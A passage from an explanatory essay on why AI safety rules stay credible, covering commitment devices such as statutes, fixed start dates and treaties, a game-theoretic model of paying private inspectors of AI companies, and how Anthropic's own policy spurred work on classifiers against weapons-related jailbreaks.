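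### What makes a promise costly to break

In the worked example, the regulator gains 2 by relaxing a promised standard of 10 for an unprepared developer, and 8 by relaxing a standard of 12. Suppose backing down also brings a loss of 3, in reputation or political effort. The regulator will enforce a standard of 10 but not one of 12, and the highest standard it can credibly promise is about 10.4. A larger loss from backing down lets a regulator promise a higher standard, up to a point.

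A statute is harder to abandon because changing it requires a new vote, which may be why America's exhaust limits held up better than its airbag rule. The European postponement took about eight months from proposal to law, while Anthropic could change its policy alone. Legislatures can still reverse their decisions, as Colorado's did twice.

A fixed start date helps because the rule takes effect unless someone acts to stop it. Europe's high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026 if negotiators had failed to agree on a delay, and one round of talks did fail in April. Supporters of the original date therefore only needed to block a deal. If the duties had required a further decision to start, opponents could have delayed them by blocking that decision. A fixed date protects a rule much less when almost everyone, including the public authorities, expects to miss it.

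An independent agency can shield enforcement of the rules from politicians under pressure to ease them. The EU's AI Office lacks that separation because it is part of the Commission, which proposed the postponement. Its resources also depend on the Union's budget. The Omnibus calls for enough permanent expert staff but doesn't bind future budget decisions.

A contract would help most where a government has promised to buy a safety method, because the inventor could sue for damages if a later government refused to pay. Developers could also write safety promises into contracts with customers, who could sue if those promises were broken. Anthropic's policy gave no outside party comparable power over its decision to drop the pause. The AI Office can now make a company's commitments binding, which is closer to a contract, but it can do so only within an investigation.

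When a treaty sets a rule, other governments must also agree to change it. The Montreal Protocol's phase-out of CFCs gave chemical companies a market for substitutes in many countries at once, so that market would have survived a reversal by one government. No treaty sets a comparable safety standard for AI developers. A treaty could also lock in a badly chosen standard, which is a serious risk because measures of AI safety are still poor.

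### Keeping inspectors interested

A rule can stop working without being repealed if its enforcers lose interest. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which private regulators inspect AI companies on the government's behalf. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection methods, and the companies see its choice before deciding whether to develop their systems safely.

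The obvious way to pay a regulator is a bounty for each unsafe company it catches. Bova and colleagues compare this with what they call vigilant incentives, under which the government always pays the regulator but takes the money back if it missed unsafe behaviour. In their main example, good detection costs the regulator 1 and exposes an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, a regulator that doesn't invest catches nobody, and the payment is 1.2. Their formulas give these profits for the regulator:

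| How companies behave | Bounty, invests | Bounty, doesn't invest | Vigilant, invests | Vigilant, doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Safe only if the regulator invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The middle row matters most. Under a bounty, a regulator that invests makes the companies act safely, so it finds nothing unsafe and earns nothing. It then stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. Under vigilant incentives, the regulator earns 0.2 by investing and loses its payment if it doesn't, so it keeps investing.

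As the first row shows, a regulator still earns more by cutting its investment if companies are safe whatever it does, even under vigilant incentives. In the simulations, regulators sometimes cut their investment for this reason, and unsafe behaviour returns. A larger payment would keep more regulators investing, but they would then also slow companies down where the risks are low.

Vigilant incentives also require the government to discover what the regulator missed. For AI, that means having a public body that can test the most capable models itself, and the lack of one was part of the reason for hiring private regulators. The model of vigilant incentives also assumes that companies can see how good a regulator's methods are, but they may not be able to judge a new test for deceptive behaviour.

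The enforcer faces a time-inconsistency problem. A government wants companies to expect careful inspection before they decide how to behave, but once they comply, inspection seems like a waste of money because it finds no violations. A public agency whose budget depended on the number of violations it found would have the same incentive as a regulator paid a bounty for each one.

Companies hire their own external auditors under the White House accord, which creates a different problem. Bova and colleagues find that a flat fee gives a regulator no reason to invest in detection if nobody can tell a good regulator from a bad one. An auditor might still worry about its reputation, but the companies choosing it may not want the strictest one.

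### Research or paperwork

There is direct evidence that an announced rule changed safety research at Anthropic, but the company set that rule itself. Its policy required strong protection against people who try to trick a model into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky says researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, largely because of this requirement. He believes Anthropic would not otherwise have reached the same level of protection. Anthropic deployed the safeguards in May 2025.

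This testimony comes from someone who helped to invent such policies and had worked on this one, so he has reason to think well of it. But he isn't sure that the protection was worth all the effort, and he worries that a focus on preventing model theft drew attention away from more ordinary security.

At the higher levels, however, the urgency disappeared because nobody saw a realistic way to meet them in time. Staff could gamble on projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon. Karnofsky concludes from this that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. A single company's experience can't establish that, but it fits the theory that very strict standards lose their effect because people expect relief from them.

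The laws in force are less likely to change research directly, because most of them require documents. Publishing a safety framework costs a company about the same whether or not its research succeeds, so the requirement adds an expense but no reason to do research. Anthropic meets the Californian, New York and European requirements partly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

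Paperwork can still lead to research. When Anthropic wrote a report justifying its safeguards in 2025, staff learned where the weaknesses were by gathering the evidence. Later, when someone proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report. A legal duty to publish could have a similar effect, provided someone outside the company reads the documents closely enough to embarrass it.

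Events also happened in a different order than in the commitment models. Anthropic's policy came first, and the laws that require similar frameworks followed. Karnofsky observes that it is much easier for governments to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. He hopes developers will adopt more safety practices that don't slow them down, so that laws can then make those practices compulsory. But a developer that dislikes regulation could avoid showing that a costly safeguard works, so that governments don't require it (the ratchet effect). Anthropic's willingness to go first suggests that it expected to gain from rules that also bind its competitors.
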